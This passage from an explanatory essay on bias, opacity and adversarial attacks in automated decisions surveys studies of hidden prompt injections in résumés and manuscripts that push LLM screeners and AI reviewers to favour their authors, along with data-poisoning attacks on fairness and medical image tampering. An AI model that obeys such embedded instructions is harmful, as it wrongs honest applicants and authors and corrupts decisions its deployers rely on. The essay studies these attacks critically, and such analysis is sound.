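These scenarios are hypothetical, and a dishonest doctor has simpler methods, such as submitting another patient's image. Finlayson and colleagues reply that medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a swap, but an altered image would still match the right patient. A doctor could also alter only the images of borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree. These points make the attack plausible, but upcoding already happens and requires no mathematics. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that upcoding is arguably an adversarial attack on payment software, because it can involve finding combinations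 of codes that are each true but together produce an unusually high payment.

A hospital could defend itself with adversarial training, but that tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, so protecting against fraud would lead to some wrong diagnoses for patients of honest doctors. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also recommend changing how hospitals handle images. A camera could store a digital fingerprint of each image as soon as it is taken, which would reveal later changes to the image but not tampering with the camera. The researchers also warn that hospitals are slow to replace software. In 2013, most American hospitals still used a list of diagnostic codes published in 1978. A hospital may therefore go on using a system for years after learning of a weakness, without the excuse of not knowing about it.

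### Hidden text in job applications

Many attacks come from the people the decision is about. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a detector searched 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment software company hireEZ for text that software can read but people cannot see. It flagged 2,030, about 1 percent. More than 90 percent of these contained no instructions, and most of their hidden text was skills, work experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, presumably to get past keyword searches.

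The 1 percent figure could be too high or too low. The researchers checked flags by hand and estimated that about 14 percent were mistakes, caused by things like decorative text or fragments left by file conversion. They also checked 100 résumés that had passed and found nothing hidden, but with a sample of that size, the detector could still have missed something in as many as 3 percent of the résumés it passed.

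Zhang and colleagues write that hidden text in résumés has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In their longer data series, the share of résumés with hidden text rose from between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until 2023 to about 1.2 percent in 2024, then fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. In their other collection, the number of such résumés kept growing because applications increased faster than the share fell.

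Other estimates vary widely. The Star (2025) reports that ManpowerGroup, the largest American staffing firm, finds hidden text in roughly 10 percent of the résumés it scans with AI. According to The Independent, the firm estimates that fewer than 10 percent of all its résumés contain hidden text, while the hiring platform Greenhouse finds AI prompts and similar tricks in 1 percent of applications. But 41 percent of American job seekers in a Greenhouse survey, reported by Fortune (2025), said they had used hidden text. Greenhouse's two figures may both be right, since one is a share of applications and the other is a share of people. If those job seekers hid text in about one in forty of their applications, about 1 percent of all applications would contain it.

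Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for a technical support job, after adding a sentence to one résumé that either praised the applicant or ordered the model to prefer her. When the applicants were equally experienced, praise moved her up an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. An order moved her up 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini, and each place she gained moved another applicant down.

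In another test, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had only five. An instruction in the résumé of one of the less experienced applicants moved her up an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Baxi and colleagues say that weaker applicants can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, which seems too mild for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the model would otherwise have ranked the less experienced applicants in the bottom five places, their average position would have been eighth, and a gain of 6.5 places would move one of them nearly to the top.

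The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick. Among equally experienced applicants ranked by DeepSeek-V3.2, it almost vanished once about 80 percent of them used it. At that point, only the honest minority would be at a disadvantage. These results come from one job, short additions and two models that are no longer among the strongest, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

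An employer that rejects every résumé with hidden text could wrong innocent applicants. Besides the false alarms, some people may have used a free template without knowing it contained hidden text, as Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* points out. It would be fairer to delete the hidden text, judge the rest and ask the applicant about what was deleted.

### Hidden instructions to reviewers

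Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers give the paper to a language model, often against the rules, and some authors have tried to exploit this. In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers on one public website that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Lin found none in published, peer-reviewed papers, but authors could remove the instructions before publication, so 18 is a minimum.

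This seems to have happened in at least one case. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates scientific misconduct, found a hidden instruction in a figure in the early public version of a paper. The journal's version did not contain it. Retraction Watch also describes another paper, in a biomedical engineering journal, whose published version contained a hidden instruction. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted that paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

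Such instructions work much better on some models than on others. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had twelve models review 898 conference papers with and without one hidden instruction. Among papers that scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, adding it raised about two thirds to 8 or more with GPT-4o-mini and some Gemini models, but under 2 percent with GPT-5.4. If an inflated score gets a paper accepted, a conference with limited places may reject a better one, and readers may rely on findings that nobody examined properly.

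A model that ignores hidden instructions can still be influenced by wording. With GPT-5.4 mini, the hidden instruction raised none of the low-scoring papers to 8. But *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rephrasing a paper's abstract, without changing the science, raised the same model's ratings by 0.88 points out of 10 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 1.31. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which changing only the presentation raised scores by an average of 1.21 points.

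Some people defend hidden instructions as traps for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin answers that a real trap would not benefit the author. It might, for instance, tell the model to review a different paper. The instructions in the 18 papers all asked for favourable treatment.

Conferences have since used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who break rules on AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how the organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, hid instructions in every submission in 2026 and caught hundreds of reviewers using AI when they were not supposed to. The conference rejected just under 500 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, over violations of its rules on AI in reviewing. Another conference, NeurIPS, hid instructions that made a model use telltale phrases. One of its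 reviewers, Sören Auer, noticed the text, assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected their paper. He reversed his decision when he found hidden text in a second paper, but a reviewer with only one paper might not have realised the mistake. The defence therefore exposed honest authors to suspicion of cheating, with no way for them to know.

### Gaming and legitimate adaptation

Most of what applicants do to make a good impression is harmless. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) accepts matching a résumé's wording to the job, condemns inventing qualifications, and treats hidden keywords as a grey area.

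A person can legitimately adapt to a system by changing the fact it is meant to measure or by making that fact easier to see. An applicant does the first when she learns a programming language and adds it to her résumé, and the second when she describes an existing skill in the employer's own terms. Gaming changes the input without doing either. It becomes an adversarial attack when the person intends the output to be wrong, as when an unqualified applicant invents a degree.

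Hidden keywords are hard to classify because they may be true. A skilled programmer who lists her real skills in invisible text may want only a correct result. This is still unfair, because the recruiter cannot see the text and applicants who trust the process do not use it. A hidden instruction to prefer her is worse, because it would have the same effect if she had no skills. Unlike hidden keywords, a reworded abstract is visible to everyone, but it adds no information about the science. Gal notes that such rewording is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. Punishing authors for it would therefore be a mistake, and the organisers would do better to stop relying on a reviewer so easily swayed by style.

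### Who pays for protection against gaming

Economists and computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule. The Contestant, who knows the rule, may then spend money or effort to change her input before the Jury applies the rule. The Jury wants to classify her original input correctly, and she wants a favourable result that is worth what she spends.

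Suppose a bank considers people with at least $5,000 of their own savings to be safe borrowers, and checks the balance on one day. Approval is worth $300 to each applicant. An applicant can inflate her balance for that day with a short loan, which costs her 10 cents for each extra dollar. She will spend up to $300, so she can add up to $3,000. If the bank requires $5,000, everyone with at least $2,000 will get through. If it anticipates this and requires $8,000, only people with at least $5,000 of their own can afford to reach the cutoff. (The figures are invented.)

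| Applicant's own savings | Result if the bank requires $5,000 | Result if the bank requires $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Pays $300, approved | Refused |
| $5,000 | Approved at no cost | Pays $300, approved |
| $7,000 | Approved at no cost | Pays $100, approved |
| $8,000 | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

The higher cutoff sorts everyone correctly if all applicants are willing to inflate their balances when it benefits them. For a broad class of costs, Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to calculate rules that come close to the best possible accuracy. But the bank achieves this accuracy by making safe borrowers pay to look safer than they are. An applicant with $7,000 who thinks it dishonest to inflate her balance will be refused, although the bank would have approved her under the lower cutoff.

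Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove that this holds more generally. In their model, whenever the institution gains by making its rule more conservative, the burden on the people it judges increases. They also show that the harm can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups.

Suppose some applicants in the example have poor access to credit, and inflating a balance costs them 20 cents per dollar. They can add only $1,500, so with a cutoff of $8,000 they need $6,500 of their own, and the bank refuses safe borrowers who have less. Lowering the cutoff to $6,500 would make the bank's decisions about this group correct, but applicants who can borrow at 10 cents would then get through with only $3,500 of their own. A cutoff between these two would cause some errors of each kind. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018)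 finds the same pattern in general, with people wrongly rejected when manipulation is harder for them and wrongly accepted when it is easier.

Besides moving the cutoff, the bank could ask for six months of balances, which are much harder to inflate, though this would exclude people who opened an account recently. It could also give more weight to things that applicants can change only by becoming safer borrowers. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the correct decision depends on a person's original input. This is right for someone who borrows money for a day to raise her balance, but wrong for someone who has really paid off $5,000 of debt. A bank that treated the second person as a cheat would punish her for following a good counterfactual explanation.

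### Attack as resistance

Making a system harder to attack benefits the people it is used on only if the deployer is entitled to use it on them. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) argues that people seldom have a full say in the systems imposed on them, that some of them may attack a system for good reasons, and that securing it can therefore do harm. Its main example is face recognition. If police unlawfully scan a crowd of demonstrators, someone who wears a pattern that defeats the software is protecting a right that the police have ignored. A better defence against such patterns would make the unlawful surveillance more effective, and the contest between attackers and defenders might lead to even more invasive surveillance.

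This conclusion faces several objections. The person who evades the software decides for herself that its use is unjust, and a man wanted for murder can wear the same pattern. Evasion is also secret, whereas John Rawls's account of civil disobedience requires a public act, which lets other citizens judge the protester's reasons. Someone else may also suffer, because a search that fails to recognise the demonstrator might return another person's name, and police have arrested innocent people because of false matches.

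The point about the murderer is weaker than it seems, because curtains and sunglasses also help criminals and nobody concludes that innocent people should give them up. The worry about judging one's own case is more serious, but it largely disappears when a law or a court has already forbidden the surveillance and the police continue it anyway. Expecting demonstrators to rely on the courts alone would then be demanding, since a ruling next year cannot undo an arrest today. The risk to third parties remains, so an attack that only prevents a match is much easier to defend than one designed to produce a match with somebody else. The case for evasion is far weaker where the surveillance is lawful and people can challenge it effectively.

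Some job seekers might claim the same justification. According to the Greenhouse report that Fortune describes, applicants may see using AI as a way to make hiring fairer to them now that employers use it to filter them. Someone whom a biased filter would reject has a real grievance. But unlike a demonstrator who hides her face, an applicant who games a ranking puts others at a disadvantage, including applicants whom the same filter treats just as badly and who don't know how to game it.

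## How the three limitations differ and how they interact

Bias, opacity and vulnerability to attack often occur in the same system, but each can occur without the other two. Fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. People may also use one limitation to get around another. For example, an applicant who games a biased filter is responding to its bias by exploiting its vulnerability to attack.

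### One lender, three faults

Suppose a lender publishes its rule for small loans on its website. Applicants need 70 points. They get 40 for a steady income, 40 for having missed no payments and 20 for three years in the same job, but lose 35 if they live in one of twelve listed postcodes. People in those postcodes repay as often as others with the same record, and the lender states on the website that it deducts the points because its founder has a low opinion of those districts. The lender takes every fact from official records, so applicants have nothing to falsify. A woman who meets all three criteria but lives in a listed postcode scores 65 and is refused, and she knows exactly why. The rule is biased, but it is neither opaque to her nor open to attack.

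The lender then replaces the table with a neural network that uses the same verified facts. Auditors compare its errors across groups, resubmit applications with one detail changed, and find no unjustified disparity. But the refusal letters include no reasons, because even the lender's engineers don't know why the network refuses an application. Of the three limitations, this version has only opacity. Its freedom from bias has to be stipulated, since auditors can only test for the disparities they think of.

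In a third version, the lender approves anyone whose income is at least three times their rent. Everyone can understand the rule, and it predicts repayment equally well for every group. The lender verifies applicants' incomes but not their rents, which they type in themselves. A man who earns $2,100 a month and pays $900 in rent does not qualify, so he types $500 and gets the loan.

When this last rule refuses an honest applicant and approves a liar with the same income and rent, the error is the liar's approval, because the rule justifies the honest applicant's refusal. The complaint that the rule is biased against honest people becomes stronger if the lender covers its losses by demanding an income of four times the rent from everyone. Some honest applicants who could afford the loan are then refused because other people lie, and a lender that knows this and carries on is treating them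 worse without a good reason.

| | Bias | Opacity | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The system treats some people worse without adequate justification | A person cannot know why the system gave its output | Someone makes the system give a wrong output |
| Must anyone intend it? | No | No, though companies may keep secrets on purpose | Yes |
| Does it show in average performance? | Often not, especially if the group is small | No | Not unless the testers include attacks |
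| Which claim of the affected person does it defeat? | To be judged on the same terms as others | To understand the decision and reply to it | To have cases decided on genuine information |
| What evidence detects it? | Comparisons between groups and matched applications | Checking whether the person can find and use the reason | Attempts by skilled people to fool the system |
| What repairs it? | A better label, better data or a different rule | Disclosure, a simpler model or a reliable explanation | Verified inputs, protected training data or adversarial training |

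A lender that answers one of these claims has not answered the others. An applicant who was refused a loan cannot learn why from an audit showing equal error rates, and if the lender clearly states the reason, it may still be unacceptable.

### Advice and deception from the same calculation

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples test these distinctions, because nearly the same calculation produces both. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes it as a search for the input x′ that minimises

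d(x, x′) + λ × d′(f(x′), y)

Here x is the original application, f is the model and y is the output somebody wants. The term d measures how far the altered application is from the original, d′ measures how far the model's output is from y, and λ sets the balance between these two distances.

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning. People understand a change in salary, but a change in thousands of pixels means nothing to them. Freiesleben replies that the two cannot be the same thing, because a classifier that never makes a mistake would have no adversarial examples but would still have counterfactuals, such as the smallest change that turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 9.

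According to Freiesleben, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must also be the closest input that changes the output, but an attacker can use any input that is close enough. In his loan example, the bank could tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. She could also trick the system by claiming two more pets than she has, if the model rewards pets.

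In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for producing counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and set upper limits on how much their results can differ. This is compatible with Freiesleben's distinction, since two methods can return the same input without establishing whether the model is right about it.

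Freiesleben also explains why the search tends to produce useful advice for loan applicants but adversarial examples for pictures. The training pictures cover only a tiny part of all possible pictures, so the nearest picture with a different label is probably unlike anything the model has learned from. A loan application has few entries, these depend on one another in simpler ways, and designers can restrict the search to realistic changes.

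However, misclassification is not quite a sufficient test for decisions about people. If the applicant falsely reports the higher salary, the model may correctly predict that people with that salary usually repay, but the bank's decision about her is still wrong. The entry on the form is the same whether she got a raise or invented one, so nobody can tell advice from deception by examining only the model and its input. The bank also has to check whether the input is true.

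### A model that read the markings on X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) describe a fault that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three limitations. They trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of recently published systems. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from one American hospital, so any systematic difference between the sources also separated positive from negative images.

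The networks did well on held-back images from the same collection but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Saliency maps often highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the body, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. When the researchers pasted in a marker more common in positive images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. Swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds.

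These networks made ordinary errors because they relied on a sign that has no stable connection with the disease, just as the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records was unreliable. Nobody attacked the networks, and their mistakes need not fall on any particular group of patients. Opacity helped to hide the fault but was not the fault itself, since a printed rule that gave ten points for a certain style of marker would be just as useless.

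Such an error can become any of the other problems. It becomes bias if the misleading marker is common at hospitals that mainly treat one group, and a dishonest clinic could add the marker to get the diagnosis it wants. A system with this fault can still pass a test at a new hospital. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so a network that relied on it would do fairly well on both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explainable AI. Their work supports a slightly different lesson, since the saliency maps suggested where to look, but swapping the markers showed what the networks were using.

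### How opacity hides bias

Opacity probably delays the discovery of bias, but it is hard to say by how long. If hospitals had known that the health algorithm predicted costs, a doctor might have become suspicious sooner. Measuring the bias would still have required patients' records, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not need the formula once they had those records. An auditor who has only a model's explanations is in a weaker position. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, language models that favoured some applicants by race or sex never mentioned either in their reasoning.

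Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that post-hoc explanations can themselves work less well for some groups. They tested four explanation methods on models that predicted income, success in the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. They measured fidelity, which is how closely a simple explanatory model reproduces the black box's outputs. Fidelity was up to 21 percent lower than the average for disadvantaged groups. Retraining the explanatory models to give these groups more weight narrowed the differences in some settings but did not eliminate them.

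Such differences can conceal bias in the black box. Suppose a network approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, while the simple model that explains it approves 55 percent of men and 50 percent of women. The explanation would show a gap of 5 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the explanation's average errors for the two groups. Here the explanation is 5 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women, which accounts for the missing 15 points. Unequal errors can also make a fair network look biased.

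A developer can also deliberately make a biased model look harmless to common explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP.

### When some groups are easier to attack

A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups and still leave one more exposed to attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that gets every case right, though some cases lie closer than others to the boundary where its answer changes. An attacker who can change each case by up to a fixed amount could push 70 percent of one subgroup across the boundary but only 30 percent of the other. A different boundary, also perfectly accurate, would expose 30 percent of each, so an auditor who compared only error rates could not distinguish the two classifiers.

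Nanda and colleagues then tested networks that guess a person's age group from a photograph. Images labelled "black" tended to be easier to attack than the rest in every network tested, and images labelled "Asian" tended to be harder. In another collection of faces, divided only by sex, a simple model showed little difference. The exact distance to the boundary is impractical to calculate for a deep network, so the researchers estimated it from the size of the changes that fooled the network. On a simple model where they could calculate it, the estimates gave the right direction for 125 of 151 groupings of the data.

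They call the work largely observational, and the networks were right about age only 66 to 71 percent of the time. The work does not show that banks' identity checks have the same weakness. If they did, a thief could more easily impersonate customers from the less protected group, and the bank would not detect the problem with an ordinary accuracy test.

### What adversarial training does to the gaps

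Training a model to resist attacks can make its performance more uneven across classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in each class. The table gives the percentage of pictures the networks got wrong.

| Class | Ordinary training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, under attack |
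|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked picture, so adversarial training improved accuracy under attack in all four classes. The improvement was smallest for cats, which also lost the most accuracy on unaltered pictures. The accuracy gap between cats and cars on those pictures grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points.

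Xu and colleagues proved that this must happen in a simple case with two classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose a model sorts cases by a single number. The easy class averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The cutoff with the fewest errors is about −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8 percent of the easy class and 12.1 percent of the hard one. If an attacker can move every case by 1 towards the other class, the best cutoff against the attack is about 0.24. On unaltered cases, this cutoff misclassifies 1.3 percent of the easy class and 18.9 percent of the hard one. The cutoff moves away from the easy class because its cases are packed closely together, so protecting them prevents more errors in total.

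The proof covers only this simple kind of data, and the experiments concern cats and cars, not groups of people. Later researchers have reduced the gaps. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists several methods that give weaker classes more weight in training or allow a different size of attack for each class.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) studied how models' predictions differed between men and women. They trained models on 45,222 people's records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, without telling the models anyone's sex. An attacker could change six numerical entries, such as age and weekly working hours. The table shows how a small neural network performed under the strongest attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.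 The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the network labelled a larger share of men than of women as high earners.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap among everyone | Gap among actual high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap among everyone | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |

Without an attack, the ordinary network's gap among everyone was 18.6 points, so the attack added 5.6. Adversarial training reduced that increase to 0.6 points but left nearly all of the original gap. The limit then halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. It also reversed the gap among actual high earners, so the network now recognised women more often than men. This is a well-known conflict between fairness criteria when base rates differ.

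These results weaken the claim that robustness and fairness are opposed. Adversarial training prevented attacks from widening one gap, and the model with the limit was both fairer by that measure and more accurate under attack than the ordinary one. But the effect depends on the measure. In a simpler model tested without an attack, adversarial training increased the gap among actual high earners from 12.2 to 17.3 points, though this figure varied considerably between the three runs. The study also used only one set of records. The finding that adversarial training harms disadvantaged people therefore applies to some models and measures, and can't be assumed to hold in general.

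### Poisoning a model to make it unfair

An attacker may want a model to be biased. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an attack that adds false records to the training data. The attacker searches for the record that, when included in training, makes the model's errors favour the privileged group the most, then repeats the search for further records.

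The researchers tried this on ProPublica's COMPAS data, using 6,167 defendants. Poisoning increased the models' unequal treatment of the groups more than it reduced their accuracy. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy did much less damage to fairness. The method also worked when the attacker knew only similar data and practised on a substitute model, but once false records exceeded about 20 percent, accuracy could fall sharply enough to reveal the attack. Decision trees resisted the attack better than models based on weighted sums. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) likewise argues that attacks on accuracy do not necessarily harm fairness, so a deployer that monitors only accuracy may miss an attack on fairness.

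Better training methods cannot always prevent this. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, consider an attacker who can replace a randomly chosen share α of the training records. They proved that, for any training method, there are situations in which the attacker has at least an even chance of producing a model that is as accurate as possible but has an unnecessarily large gap in approval rates. The gap exceeds that of an equally accurate alternative by at least α/(2P), capped at 1, where P is the smaller group's share of the population. With 1 percent of the records corrupted, the extra gap is at least 1 percentage point if the groups are equal in size, 5 points if the smaller group is 10 percent of the population, and 25 points if it is 2 percent.

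More data would not help. The proof describes two populations that differ only in a few rare kinds of record, and a different model is fair in each. The attacker adds false records that make the two populations look identical, so no method can distinguish them. Konstantinov and Lampert warn that the resulting bias might go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the deployer does not record which group people belong to when using the model.

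The theorem assumes that the method must choose from a fixed list of models that always give the same answer to the same input. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, show that the loss of accuracy is smaller for some fairness requirements if a model may sometimes decide at random, regardless of the application. If approval rates must be equal across groups, the loss is then roughly proportional to α, about the same as an attacker could cause without any fairness requirement. If approval rates must be equal among people who deserve approval, the loss is proportional to the square root of α. But if both kinds of error rate must be equal across groups, a small amount of corruption can still cause a large loss.

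This is more reassuring about accuracy than about fairness. The method equalizes approval rates in the corrupted data, the only data the lender has, so the true rates may still differ. Under Blum and colleagues' formula, 1 percent corruption could make the apparent approval rate of a group that is 10 percent of the population wrong by up to about 9 percentage points. Random decisions also create a new difficulty for the applicant. A lender could truthfully tell her that she lost a lottery, but she could not use that reason to improve her next application.

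### Simple models and disadvantaged applicants

Making a model easier to understand can also conflict with fairness. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) imagine an institution that ranks applicants and admits those ranked highest. Applicants with the same features are equally qualified whatever their group, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that indicate high quality. A simple rule ignores some features and gives applicants who differ only in those features the average of their scores. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by the average quality of the people it admits and the disadvantaged group's share of those admitted. They prove that for every such simple rule, there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate, and better on both at some rate.

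Their example is a college that stops reading essays. Suppose it has 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged applicants with equal grades, and that 60 of the advantaged applicants and 30 of the disadvantaged ones wrote strong essays. (These numbers are invented.) If the college ignores essays and admits 30 people at random, about 45 percent of them will be strong writers and about half will be disadvantaged. If it instead reads the essays and admits the 30 disadvantaged applicants who wrote strong ones, both figures rise to 100 percent.

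The simple rule also gives the college a reason to consider group membership. Once the college stops reading essays, it would give an advantaged applicant a 60 percent chance of being a strong writer and a disadvantaged applicant a 30 percent chance. A college that wants strong writers would therefore prefer the advantaged applicant, even to a disadvantaged one who wrote an excellent essay.

This conflict is proved, but it is a weaker argument for black boxes than it appears. In the example, the better rule gives priority to strong essays only when they come from disadvantaged applicants, and advantaged applicants might reasonably object. If the college read everyone's essays and admitted the 90 strong writers, only a third of them would be disadvantaged, compared with half under the simple rule. Under the theorem, some complex rule is better on both measures, but the most accurate rule need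 not be, so a lender that adopts a neural network to increase its profits may not end up with the fairer rule. The result also depends on how Kleinberg and Mullainathan define simplicity, and they accept that readable models may be easier to check for bias.

### What disclosure gives an attacker

An explanation that helps an applicant can also help someone who wants to cheat. If a bank reveals that owning two more pets would have changed its decision, developers learn that the model has a fault and dishonest applicants learn how to exploit it. Freiesleben warns, without measuring the effect, that explanations can disclose enough about a model to make an attack possible. In medical experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, attackers without access to a model could still make it wrong most of the time by developing their attacks on a substitute model, which suggests that secrecy offers limited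 protection. A single explanation reveals far less than full access, so withholding it may protect the system very little.

The danger depends mainly on whether people can falsify the input that the explanation mentions. Telling an applicant that missed payments lowered her score does not help a cheat if the lender gets its payment records from a credit agency. Publishing the rule about rent makes lying easier, but applicants could already guess that a lower rent looks better. The lender would gain more by asking for a copy of the lease than by hiding the rule.

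The conflict is harder to avoid when the deployer cannot check the input. A bank that explains exactly which card payment patterns it blocks also tells thieves which patterns to avoid. But an innocent customer whose card stops working abroad also has reason to want an explanation. The bank could tell her which payment caused the block without publishing the whole rule, although a thief with many stolen cards could collect such explanations and work out much of the rule.

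## What could justify relying on such a decision

Most drivers cannot explain how their brakes work, but they have good reason to rely on them, because brakes almost always work. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this reasoning to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than any scientist could check. According to their theory, computational reliabilism, a scientist is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, one that tends to produce many more true results than false ones. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine gives no reason to expect another.

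The scientist also needs grounds for thinking that the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successful and failed uses
- the judgement of experts, which they consider weak on its own

These grounds also need support. For example, a simulation that starts from random numbers is only as reliable as the program that generates them.

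Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. Applied to a decision about one person, the argument could run as follows:

1. The system has been right at a known, high rate.
2. This person's case resembles the cases in the tests.
3. Conditions have not changed since the tests, and nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail.
4. The deployer can find and correct the system's errors.
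5. Therefore the deployer may rely on the output about this person without knowing how the system produced it.

Durán and Formanek wrote about what scientists may believe. A decision about a person also needs the claim about correcting errors, because a system that is right 95 percent of the time is still wrong about one person in twenty. Even with that claim, the conclusion is provisional. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving people "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn.

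### Knowing how often the system is right

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain when a test can establish a success rate. The test cases must be a random sample of the cases the system will face, and the developers must not have used them to choose the model. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits the risk of being misled. With n test cases, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by t or more is at most

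2e^(−2nt²)

For 1,000 cases, the chance of being off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3 percent. But if only 50 of those cases come from a minority group, the formula gives a limit of 156 percent for that group, which guarantees nothing. A bank could therefore have excellent evidence that its model is accurate overall but very little that it is accurate for applicants from that group.

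Bias can also enter through the label. The health algorithm predicted costs well, but its success at predicting costs was not what mattered to patients. A high success rate may also mean little when the condition is rare. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if 2 percent of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever detects it will still be right nearly all the time.

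Reliabilists can reply that these are failures of reliability, which better tests would expose. Durán also denies that accuracy alone makes a system reliable. His example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. Given one photograph of each kind, it assigned the higher score to the criminal about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the network did no better than guessing, so it had evidently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the network's score does not justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network has no connection with accepted knowledge about either.

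This seems right, but it makes the theory depend on transparency more than it first appears to. To judge whether a prediction fits accepted knowledge, a deployer needs at least a rough idea of what the system responds to. Reliability also does not answer every complaint of bias. An employer whose model accurately predicts that union members will ask for higher pay is justified in believing the prediction, but still has no right to reject them on that basis.

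### Whether this case is like the others

A system that is reliable in one place may be unreliable in another. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors. Buijsman notes in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that AI systems are typically reliable over a substantial local range of cases but unreliable over all possible inputs. Whether to rely on a decision then depends on whether the applicant's case falls inside that range.

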